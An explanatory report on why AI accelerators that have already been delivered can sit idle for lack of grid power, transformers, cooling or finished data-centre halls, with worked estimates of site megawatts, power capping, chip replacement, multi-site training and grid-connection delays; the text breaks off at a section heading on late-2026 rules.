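# How power, transformers and cooling can limit the use of AI accelerators that have already been built

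## What an accelerator needs before it can run

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). To run, an accelerator needs a finished building, electricity at the right voltage and a way to remove its heat. Chips can arrive before these are all ready, so a company can own accelerators worth billions of dollars and be unable to switch them on.

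Amazon seems to be in this position. *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (TechSpot, 2026) summarises internal emails about the company's cloud division that Business Insider saw. The division expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more every month after that. Some of its American sites lacked the power to run them, so the racks went into warehouses, and one team complained that there was no clear forecast for installing them. Amazon called the storage "best business practice", and a buyer who fears a shortage next year has a reason to take delivery early. It is still a change for Amazon, whose managers have said that they typically buy servers "a few months" before a data centre opens (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*).

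TechRadar reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has spoken of having chips that he could not plug in. Fortune (2025) described finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, standing empty while their owners waited for electricity, including one with four floors of vacant halls.

### Chips, racks and data centres

Operators mount accelerators in racks, which are cabinets of servers powered and cooled as one unit. A data centre is one or more buildings full of racks, with the equipment that powers and cools them. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts.

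Companies gather so many chips in one place because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes an enormous number of calculations. Training is the process in which a model learns patterns from data. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator of the previous few years, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that most training uses, so one H100 would need some 8,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which would take 29 days if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At a third of the maximum, the run would take about three months.

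The chips also have to work together. At each step, every chip does part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others before continuing, so operators pack them closely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analysed over 500 systems, found that the leading ones had more than 100,000 chips by early 2025. AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, and they need still more to answer users' requests.

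### Electricity in, heat out

A power plant generates alternating current, and a transformer at the plant raises the voltage, often to hundreds of thousands of volts, for transmission. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current needed to carry the same power to a tenth, and cuts the energy lost as heat in the line to a hundredth, because that loss grows with the square of the current. The line ends at a substation near the data centre, where a step-down transformer lowers the voltage and switchgear (the breakers and switches that connect, isolate and protect circuits) divides the supply among the buildings. Inside each building, a distribution system of cables, smaller transformers and backup supplies carries power to the racks. Power supplies then convert the alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to around one volt. Some sites generate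 their own electricity and don't need the transmission line, at least for a while. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a rack that draws 100 kilowatts needs cooling that removes 100 kilowatts for as long as it runs. Fans cannot move enough air through such a small space, so the rack needs liquid cooling. A coolant flows through metal plates pressed against the chips, then leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate water loop. The water carries the heat out of the hall to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils, while a water-cooled chiller passes the heat to another water loop that runs to a cooling tower, where evaporation removes it. If the flow stops anywhere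 along this path, the chips have to slow down or shut off within minutes.

### Watts and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, measured in watt-hours. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for half an hour uses 500 watt-hours. Ostrovsky estimates that a short exchange with a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

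The number of chips that can run depends on the available power rather than the energy supplied over a year. A site that drew 300 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) continuously would use 2.6 million megawatt-hours in a year. Data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a site with 300 MW of capacity would probably use 1.6 to 2.1 million. The connection must be able to deliver 300 MW even at six o'clock on a hot August evening, and a utility may be unable to do that even if it has enough energy to sell over the year.

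A data centre's capacity in megawatts can mean either its IT power or its facility power. IT power is what the servers, storage and network equipment draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is what the site's supply has to provide. Facility power divided by IT power is the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so 100 MW of IT power needs 120 to 140 MW from the supply. Announcements often give a figure in megawatts without labelling it as IT or facility power, and a reader who guesses wrong will be out by 20–40%. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. At a PUE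 of 1.2, it needs a supply of more than 1,240 MW.

### The binding constraint

An accelerator that lacks any one of its requirements does not run at all. The number running at a site is therefore the smallest of five numbers:

**chips running = min(chips delivered, chips the power supply supports, chips the electrical equipment supports, chips the cooling supports, chips the finished halls can hold)**

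Every term is a number of chips, so the terms can be compared directly. If each chip accounts for 3 kW of facility power, a 30 MW supply counts as 10,000 chips. The lowest term is the binding constraint, and increasing the others does not let more chips run. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, and use it for goods that need their inputs in fixed proportions.

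A hypothetical small site has received 1,000 chips. Its electricity supply can support 800 of them, its transformers and switchgear 600, its cooling 900, and its halls all 1,000. The table shows three changes the owner might make, each starting from this position.

| | Chips delivered | Power supply | Electrical equipment | Cooling | Halls | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 900 | 1,000 | **600** |
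| Buy 500 more chips | 1,500 | 800 | 600 | 900 | 1,000 | **600** |
| Secure power for 400 more | 1,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 900 | 1,000 | **600** |
| Install electrical equipment for 300 more | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | **800** |

The extra chips and power are of no use for now. Only the extra electrical equipment helps, but an owner who buys enough for 300 chips can use only 200 chips' worth of it, because the power supply then becomes the limit.

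Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data centre, but a delay to any single part of the power chain can stop the whole project, according to a Tom's Hardware report that Slashdot carried in 2026.

The formula is a little too rigid, because operators can change how much power each chip needs. They can cap each chip's power draw and run more chips, each somewhat slower. They can also replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt, an option that Bryant attributes to the research firm BloombergNEF. Both moves change the numbers that go into the formula, but the smallest number still sets the limit. A hall with air conditioning and wiring for 10-kilowatt racks cannot take 100-kilowatt racks without a refit, so it counts as zero in the last term until the refit is finished.

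### One site, one company, the world

The scarce input at one site may not be the scarce input for the company that owns it. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips at site A, which has power for 600, and 400 chips at site B, which has power for 1,000. It runs 600 chips at A and 400 at B, leaving 400 idle at A, even though its total power could support all 1,400 chips. Adding up each input across sites and then taking the minimum therefore overestimates how many chips can run whenever the chips and the power are in different places. The company could run all its chips by moving 400 from A to B, provided that B has the cooling and the halls for them.

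Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power. Amazon reportedly receives $3 billion of Nvidia racks each month, which at that price will need roughly 115 MW of new IT power. The stock in its warehouses will grow if Amazon opens less than that for them in a typical month, and shrink if it opens more. Shrinking stock would fit Amazon's description of the storage as a sensible precaution. The reported figures cover only deliveries, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether the stock is growing or shrinking.

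Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, which is close to the peak demand of New York State and about 5% of American generating capacity. But Morgan Stanley analysts, whom Bryant cites, expect US data centre developers to fall about a third short of the electricity they would need through 2028 to run the chips expected to be sold. Both estimates can be right because a country can have spare generating capacity for most of the year while particular sites have no line, no substation or no permission to connect.

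### The forecaster's task

Figures for chip sales are much easier to find than figures for chips in use, but they include chips that are not yet running. Chipmakers book a sale when they hand the hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership. After assembly and shipping, installation can take further weeks or months. Epoch AI allows one quarter between sale and use. Some chips are therefore always in transit or on a loading dock, even when nothing is scarce. The length of this delay can change. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that it had cut the time from dock to operation for new GPUs in its largest regions by nearly half in a year. Here, an idle accelerator means one that has arrived but cannot run for lack of power, equipment, cooling or a finished building.

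Outsiders have trouble counting even installed chips. In August 2026 the Guardian used internal documents to put Microsoft's total at about 2.2 million. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* reports that Microsoft rejected the estimates as inaccurate.

Suppose the owner of a site has taken delivery of 100,000 accelerators and wants to know how many will be running in a year. At 72 to a rack, they would fill about 1,390 racks. Including supporting equipment, they need 300 MW of facility power at peak, or 3 kW each. The servers and networking cost about $6 billion at Epoch AI's prices. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis reached a similar size in September 2024, with the computing capacity of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

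The chips are already there, so the answer depends on the other four terms at that date. If the supply has reached only 200 MW, at most 66,700 chips can run, however good the cooling is. Build times elsewhere vary too much to settle the outcome. xAI got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days, while the large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took, or expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to their first gigawatt.

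Uncertainty about several terms at once also lowers the forecast. Suppose the power supply, the electrical equipment, the cooling and the halls each have an 80% chance of being ready for all 100,000 chips within the year. If their delays are independent, the chance that all four are ready is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Delays often share a cause, such as a shortage of electricians, which raises the figure, though never above 80%. A forecaster could therefore be right that each of the four is likely to be on time and still be wrong to expect that all the chips will be able to run.

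## Working out how many megawatts the accelerators need

The example site's 300 MW comes from a series of multiplications that starts with the thermal design power of one chip. This is the maker's published power rating, roughly the most the chip draws in sustained work. Three multipliers then account for the rest of the server (ordinary processors, memory and network cards), the other IT equipment, and the building's cooling and losses.

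**facility power = number of chips × rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE**

Server overhead is a server's power divided by the power of its accelerators. IT overhead is IT power divided by the power of the servers. Peak PUE is the PUE of a site running at its maximum. Epoch AI gives values of 1.53, 1.14 and 1.4 respectively for data centres full of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. The table applies them to 100,000 chips rated at 1.2 kW each.

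| What the total includes | Multiplier | Running total | Share of facility power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | – | 120 MW | 41% |
| Whole servers | 1.53 | 184 MW | 22% |
| All IT equipment | 1.14 | 209 MW | 9% |
| The whole facility | 1.4 | 293 MW | 29% |

The three overheads multiply to 2.44, so every watt at the chip requires 2.44 watts from the site's supply. Rounding the chips' share of that supply down to 40% gives a site supply of 300 MW, or 3 kW per chip.

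Someone who knows a rack's power but not the chip's rating can start one step later. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill 1,389 racks, which at 130 kW each draw about 181 MW, close to the 184 MW in the table. A rack's power already includes everything in its servers, so only the last two multipliers apply, and they bring the total to 288 MW. Applying the server overhead again would raise the estimate to over 440 MW for a site that needs about 300 MW.

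Epoch AI took the server overhead from Nvidia's specifications and the IT overhead from Nvidia's reference design for a large cluster. The peak PUE is the average of 1.44, from the Uptime Institute's sample of data centres above 30 MW, and 1.35, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. This is the least certain of the three figures because it depends heavily on cooling, and one type of chiller can be twice as efficient as another. The example site would need 251 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2, which Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies.

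The chip count can also be misread. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module that contains two GPUs, so an NVL72 rack holds 36 modules and 72 GPUs. But according to Epoch AI, industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs. A reader who counts them as modules will double the estimate of the megawatts needed.

The formula can also be used to estimate the number of chips from a site's IT power. Epoch AI often has to estimate that power from satellite images of the site's cooling equipment, then divide by the power per chip. It reports that its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is a wide margin for forecasting how many chips are running, so it is worth looking for a reliable chip count.

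### Checking the estimate against real hardware

Published power figures for the GB200 rack fall on both sides of 130 kW. Nvidia says operators normally set aside 125 kW per rack. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) uses the server maker HPE's figure of 132 kW. The example site's racks would draw 174 MW at the lower figure and 183 MW at the higher, so the choice makes little difference to the site's total.

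*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre of similar size that runs 83,000 GB200 GPUs on 150 MW. At 3 kW each, the GPUs would need 249 MW, so this site looks at first like a much worse fit.

Most of the gap can be explained. The 150 MW seems to be IT power, because the site has 60 main switchboards and Meta has traditionally budgeted 2.5 MW of IT power for each. (It planned on 2.7 MW this time, which would make 162 MW.) Meta also planned to limit each chip to 80% of its 1.2 kW maximum, or 960 W. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the other IT equipment adds about 890 W per chip, for a total of 1.85 kW. For 83,000 chips, that is 154 MW, very close to the 150 MW figure.

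Including power for cooling, Meta's switchboards can supply about 3 MW each, or 180 MW in all, which is 2.2 kW per chip. An operator with equally efficient cooling that is willing to run its chips below maximum power could therefore run the example site's 100,000 chips on about 220 MW. The 300 MW figure suits an owner with an ordinary cooling system who wants to run the chips at full power on the hottest day.

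The figures for Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, are harder to reconcile. Nvidia says 136 kW is normally set aside for each rack. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts each chip at 2.3 kW, after an increase of 500 W. At that rating, the 72 chips alone would draw 166 kW. A planning example in Nvidia's overview of its power-management software has 400 of the chips to a megawatt at a PUE of 1.1, or 164 kW of IT power for every 72 chips. The 136 kW figure may describe chips running well below their maximum power.

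If the 2.3 kW figure is right and Epoch AI's overheads still apply, each chip needs 5.6 kW of facility power, and a 300 MW site can run about 53,000 of them. With a PUE of 1.1, it could run 68,000. The 3 kW rule is for the GB200 generation, so a forecaster should work out a new figure whenever the chip changes.

Older chips need far less power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), which compares the costs of different power supplies, sizes a site with 100,000 H100s at about 131 MW. It models servers that hold eight H100s each, average 7.3 kW and never exceed 8.5 kW, so the 12,500 servers can draw up to 106 MW in total. The paper multiplies this by the PUE that the site exceeds in only 1% of hours, then adds a 5% margin. The 131 MW total implies a PUE of about 1.17.

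The newer chips' higher power draw explains only part of the difference between 131 MW and 293 MW. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its older database of GPU clusters, multiplies the H100's rated power by 1.82 to include the rest of the equipment, and then by PUE. At 700 W a chip and a PUE of 1.4, 100,000 H100s need 178 MW. The hardware accounts for the increase from 178 MW to 293 MW, while the difference between 131 MW and 178 MW comes entirely from the method. Newkirk and colleagues use measured maximum power where Epoch AI uses rated power, and they assume better cooling.

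### Rated, peak and average draw

A server's rated power is usually the sum of the ratings of its parts. Its peak draw, the most it uses in practice, is lower because the parts seldom reach their limits together. Its average draw is lower still because it includes the time the server spends waiting.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured the power drawn by one eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The server never drew more than about 8.4 kW, 18% below its rating, even with its GPUs almost fully busy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined those measurements with public benchmark data from runs on up to 64 servers.

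| H100 server with eight chips | Power |
|---|---|
| Rated | 10.2 kW |
| Highest peak in any training run | 8.8 kW |
| Highest average over a training run | 7.8 kW |
| Idle | 1.8 kW |

Using the wrong power figure can leave accelerators idle or overload the supply. At the servers' 8.5 kW peak, the 131 MW site can run 100,000 H100s. A planner who uses the rating instead will conclude that it can run only 83,000, and leave 17,000 in storage unnecessarily. A planner who uses the 7.3 kW average will conclude that it can run 116,000. When a large training job then pushes all the servers to their peak together, the operator has to slow them down or risk tripping the breakers.

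Estimates based on rated power also overstate energy use. Newkirk and colleagues found in the 2025 paper that they were off by 27–37% for training. The error can be much larger for inference (answering users' requests), because operators install enough servers for the busiest hour and many are idle the rest of the day.

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, calculate average power like this:

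**average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)**

One estimate assumes that AI servers draw 20% of their rated power when idle, and that utilisation is 80% for training and will reach 20% for inference by 2030. For an H100 server that draws 7.8 kW when busy, these assumptions give an average of 6.6 kW in training and 3.2 kW in inference, which is under a third of its rating. The inference figure is uncertain because some industry experts consulted for the estimate said that servers kept ready for instant replies may draw half their rated power while idle, which would raise it to 5.6 kW.

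Companies normally publish PUE as an average over a year, but it is higher on summer afternoons, when chillers work hardest. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of about 1.14 for American data centres that serve AI. At that average, the example site would need 238 MW for its 209 MW of IT power. If it were supplied with only that much, it would be 55 MW short on a day when the PUE reached 1.4. Meta found that for short periods in summer its cooling could use more power than planners had allowed.

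Converting annual energy use to capacity requires another ratio. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres use only about half of their grid connection capacity on average, because of spare equipment and maintenance. A site that averages 150 MW over the year may therefore have a 300 MW connection, and the unused half isn't necessarily available for more chips.

### Capping the power of each chip

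If only 200 MW of the example site's supply is ready, the owner can run 66,700 chips at full power, or limit each chip's power and run more of them.

An operator sets the power cap in software, and the chip lowers its clock speed until its power draw is within the cap. How much this slows the work depends on the job. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues tested Nvidia's H200, which is rated at 700 W, in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026). A cap on this chip slows the arithmetic circuits but leaves the memory at full speed, so a job that spends much of its time fetching data slows relatively little.

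Researchers at Emerald AI, which sells software for adjusting data centres' power use, carried out 131 training runs on up to 32 chips, with power caps from 200 W to 700 W. For each job they divided the percentage cut in chip power by the percentage loss of speed, then averaged the result over the caps. A ratio of 1 means that power and speed fall by the same percentage, and a higher ratio means that speed falls by a smaller percentage than power. Every job had an average ratio above 1. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, the median was 1.43 in pretraining (the main stage of training) and 2.10 in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a finished model.

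Capping can reduce total work even when the ratio is above 1, because the rest of the server keeps drawing power when its chips slow down. Colangelo and colleagues measured only the chips' power, which is 57% of IT power in Epoch AI's breakdown. If everything else stays constant, a 30% cut in chip power reduces the site's draw by only 17%, which makes room for 21% more chips. At a ratio of 1.27, each chip loses about 24% of its speed, so the site does 8% less work even with the extra chips. The ratio has to reach about 1.74 before capping increases total work. The typical fine-tuning job exceeds that ratio, but the typical pretraining job doesn't.

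But those ratios are averages that include very deep caps, and the first few watts removed reduce speed the least. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) measured large matrix multiplications on the H100 and H200. Between 500 W and 700 W, each extra 100 W made them only about 10% faster. Going from 700 W to 600 W therefore cuts power by 14% and speed by about 9%, a ratio of 1.6. That test consists almost entirely of arithmetic, while real training also includes periods when chips exchange data, which a cap barely slows.

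Meta worked out the best power cap for each chip at its own site before the chips arrived. Ardestani and colleagues calculate total throughput by multiplying the number of chips that fit within the power budget by the speed of each. A lower cap makes room for more chips but slows each one, so total throughput has a single peak. In their simulations of large training runs, total throughput was 9% higher with chips at 1,000 W than at the full 1,200 W, and 6% higher at 900 W. Memory bandwidth held steady down to 1,000 W and was 15% lower at 800 W. Meta settled on 80% of the maximum power.

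For the example site, a cap of 1,000 W saves 200 W at the chip and, with a PUE of 1.4, 280 W at the supply. Each chip then needs 2.72 kW, so 200 MW can run 73,500 of them, about 6,900 more than before. If Meta's simulations carry over, the site also does about 9% more work. To run all 100,000 chips, the site would have to cap each one at less than 500 W, and it would then probably do less work than with a third of its chips switched off.

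The gain can be larger for inference. *The Joule Point* (2026) considers a site with a fixed 1 MW supply that runs an image-recognition model on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. The site serves the most requests with about 5,500 cards, each capped at around 180 W. It then handles about 50% more requests than it would with uncapped cards. Adding more cards beyond that number reduces the total, because each one uses some power just to stay on. The calculation appears to leave out the power used by the servers around the cards, so a real site would gain less.

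Nvidia's MaxLPS software combines power capping with a change in how operators reserve power. Operators normally reserve each rack's maximum, even though the racks rarely reach it together. MaxLPS monitors how much power each rack is using and reallocates the unused part to other racks. In inference tests, Nvidia cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 kW to 90 kW without losing throughput, enough for 39% more racks on the same supply. For a Vera Rubin rack, it cut the reserved power from 136 kW to 101 kW. Both results are Nvidia's own, and the company says that a site that starts with mostly training work may have to begin with fewer racks.

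Slow chips do more harm in training, because a few of them delay all the others. Meta therefore lowers the power cap on every chip fed by an electrical panel when that panel nears its limit. The panel with the least spare capacity can slow a job that spans the whole site, even when other panels have unused power.

A site running many separate jobs has more freedom to choose which jobs lose power. Colangelo and colleagues simulated a mixed workload with 30% less chip power. Setting the tightest caps on the jobs that best tolerated power cuts recovered 63% of the difference between equal caps and a perfect allocation.

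Capping also complicates forecasts because the number of chips running no longer indicates how much computing a site is doing. A site that reports all its chips in operation may be running them well below full speed.

### Replacing old chips

A company with no spare power can also replace the old chips at a working site with new ones. By their ratings, an H100 needs about 1.8 kW of facility power and a GB200 about 2.9 kW, or 1.6 times as much. At the 8-bit precision common in training, the GB200 can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 2.5 times the H100's maximum, so it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt. Ardestani and colleagues put the advantage at two times because the newer chips also have faster networking and work in larger directly linked groups.

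On these figures, the power needed for 100,000 H100s would run about 61,000 GB200s. The site would run 39% fewer chips but have at least 50% more computing capacity. Forecasts therefore often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

Nvidia claims far larger gains for the next generation. According to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a Vera Rubin rack produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 rack, the GB200's successor. The figure is a best case from early inference tests on one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not yet reviewed the figure. Applying it to a whole site would be a mistake, but even a three- or fourfold advantage would give the owner of a full site a strong reason to retire working chips early.

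Replacing old chips takes time, and they do no work while it happens. The new racks also need much more cooling in a small space. Meta's GB200 site is a traditional data centre with no chilled water for its racks, so Meta puts two cooling cabinets beside each rack of 36 GPUs. This means 72 GPUs take up six cabinets (two racks and four cooling cabinets), and floor space can run out before power does.

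Replacing older chips helps the owner of the example site only if some are running elsewhere. The new chips can then be installed there and use the existing power, but the older chips will sit idle instead.

### Splitting a training run between sites

A company might have 300 MW in total but only 100 MW at any one site. This hardly matters for inference, since each request needs only a small group of chips. Training is harder to split across sites because all the chips update the same model and have to keep their copies identical.

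In October 2025, Epoch AI examined the extreme case of a 10 GW training run spread over the eastern United States. The calculation uses 23 sites, although the article's summary mentions a dozen. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect them. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, enough to complete a training run 100 times larger than Grok 4's in about 100 days.

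Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives which way to adjust each of the model's parameters. The sites pass their gradients around the ring in both directions, adding them up as they go, until every site has the same total. Each site then makes the same adjustment to its copy, and the next batch begins.

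The exchange has to be short compared with the calculation. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, training takes about 1.8 million steps, and finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI limited the delay to 5% of that time, which leaves about a quarter of a second for the exchange.

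Light in a fibre covers the 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. The larger problem is the size of the gradients, which come to about 1.15 million gigabits at 16 bits per parameter. Sending them in time requires links of 6 million gigabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. With those links, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, so the run finishes at most five days late even if no calculation overlaps with the exchange.

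Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and its installation and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, even without counting about $150 billion of server racks.

The weakest assumption is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve the training. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from experiments on much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million. If the useful limit for the imagined run were 110 million, each step would last about half a second, and the 5% allowance would be 24 milliseconds. The light's travel time alone would use that up, so laying more fibre would not help. The company would have to accept a longer delay, bring the sites closer together or find a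 method that exchanges data less often.

Smaller training runs are easier to split between data centres. A model with 2 trillion parameters, about the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has gradients totalling 32,000 gigabits. A link with MAREA's capacity could carry them in 0.16 seconds. By the time of the article, Google had trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centre buildings, and Nvidia had tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

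Epoch AI nevertheless expected companies to build bigger single sites first. Long links can fail, and a run across many sites makes it harder to schedule work and save progress. A company using many sites also has to deal with several sets of regulators and get permission to lay fibre across state lines. A single site has less technical risk because it can run any method designed for scattered sites, while a future method that needs much more communication might work only on a single site. Epoch AI predicted that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and use groups of sites for clusters above 10 GW.

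Developments since then mostly fit that prediction. The largest sites in the article were xAI's Colossus, at 350 MW, and Stargate Abilene, at 240 MW. By November 2026, the largest site had passed 1 GW of IT power. Microsoft had announced a network for training across distant regions before the article appeared, but it is also building the largest single site that Epoch AI tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028. Meta gave each GPU at its 150 MW site twice the outside network bandwidth of Nvidia's reference design because it expected the site to become part of a 1 GW cluster.

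## Getting electricity to the site

Most data centres get their electricity from the public grid. A large new site in the United States waits 48 to 60 months for a grid connection, according to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026). Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, quoted in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), says companies typically ask for power within two years. She expects 50–60% of data centre projects to open later than their owners hope.

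### Three kinds of shortage

A site may have to wait for electricity because the region has too few power plants, because the lines to the site have no spare capacity, or because the grid operator has not finished deciding whether the site can connect. These problems need different solutions, but people tend to call them all power shortages.

A region is short of generation when its power plants can't meet the highest demand of the year with some margin for breakdowns. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves the mid-Atlantic states and areas as far west as Chicago. It holds auctions years in advance to pay power plants to be available. The auction for 2028/2029 left a shortfall of 6,831 MW, according to Power Magazine, and PJM planned an emergency purchase to fill it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay,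 so PJM postponed the purchase, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

Utilities in the region then lowered their forecasts of demand from large new users. By early November, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The planned purchase could therefore shrink by more than 90% without anyone building a power plant. Forecasts of a generation shortage several years away depend mostly on how many data centres are expected to open, and they can be badly wrong in either direction.

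A place is short of transmission when the lines and substations that serve it are full, even if the region has power plants to spare. This seems to be what happened in Santa Clara. The empty halls that Fortune described in November 2025 belonged to the developers Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure. Digital Realty had applied to build there in 2019. Stack's building was meant for 48 MW, enough for 16,000 of the example site's accelerators, or 23,000 if the 48 MW covers only IT equipment. The city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, was spending $450 million on upgrades it expected to finish in 2028. Neither developer seems to have announced full power since the Fortune article, so it's safest to count both buildings as unpowered.

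The third problem is the wait for permission to connect to the grid. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that this wait matters more than any lack of energy. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

New power plants also have to wait for permission to connect, which makes the generation shortage worse. PJM's first round of applications under its reformed process contains 715 proposed plants with a total capacity of 201.5 gigawatts, about 30 times the auction shortfall. Developers will abandon many of them, and solar and wind farms can't produce their full capacity on demand, but even a small fraction would close the gap if it could connect in time.

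A forecaster can usually identify what is delaying a site by asking what would let it open sooner. A new power plant 300 km away would help a region that is short of generation, but it would not relieve a full substation in Santa Clara. A contract to buy power from a distant wind or solar farm, which Latitude Media describes as the industry's most common power strategy, doesn't get a site connected either, because it determines who pays for the energy but doesn't upgrade the lines.

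### From request to first power

The owner of the example site would first ask the local utility for 300 MW at a particular place and date. Filing a request costs little in much of the United States, so developers file for sites they may never build, sometimes requesting power in several places for the same project. Serious applicants wait behind these requests. Ghosh and colleagues note that, for many projects in the Texas queue for the years after 2026, developers have not yet submitted the studies that the grid operator requires.

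Engineers then simulate the flow of power with the new site running, including on the hottest days and after the failure of a line or a power plant, to find equipment that would overload. The results depend on the other projects in the queue. If a neighbouring project drops out, the engineers may have to repeat the work, because a line that would have overloaded may now be adequate. Since 2023, FERC has required grid operators to study requests from power plants in batches and to charge deposits that rise as a project advances. Even so, the trade group Advanced Energy United had found no evidence by June 2026 that requests were moving faster, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*.

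The study produces a list of upgrades, such as a new substation, thicker wires on an existing line or a new line. Completing these upgrades can take longer than the study, partly because large transformers can take three to four years to arrive. A new line also needs land and permits along its whole route.

Finally, the utility tests the new equipment and energises the connection, often in stages. A site may get 100 MW in one year and the rest two years later, so a forecaster needs to know how many megawatts each stage adds and when.

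A site can sometimes start operating before the upgrades are complete by accepting an interruptible connection. The utility supplies the site when the existing lines have enough capacity and cuts it off when they don't. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov that some data centres will have to choose between accepting such a connection and waiting years for full service.

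Some published waiting times are for power plants, not data centres. These include Gillett's 55 months and the five-year median that Osmonbekov cites for American projects that began operating in 2025. Both periods end when the plant opens, so they can include time the developer spent raising money or building. The 48 to 60 months from Ghosh and colleagues is for data centres, but it is an approximate planning figure rather than an average of completed projects.

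### The rules in late 2026

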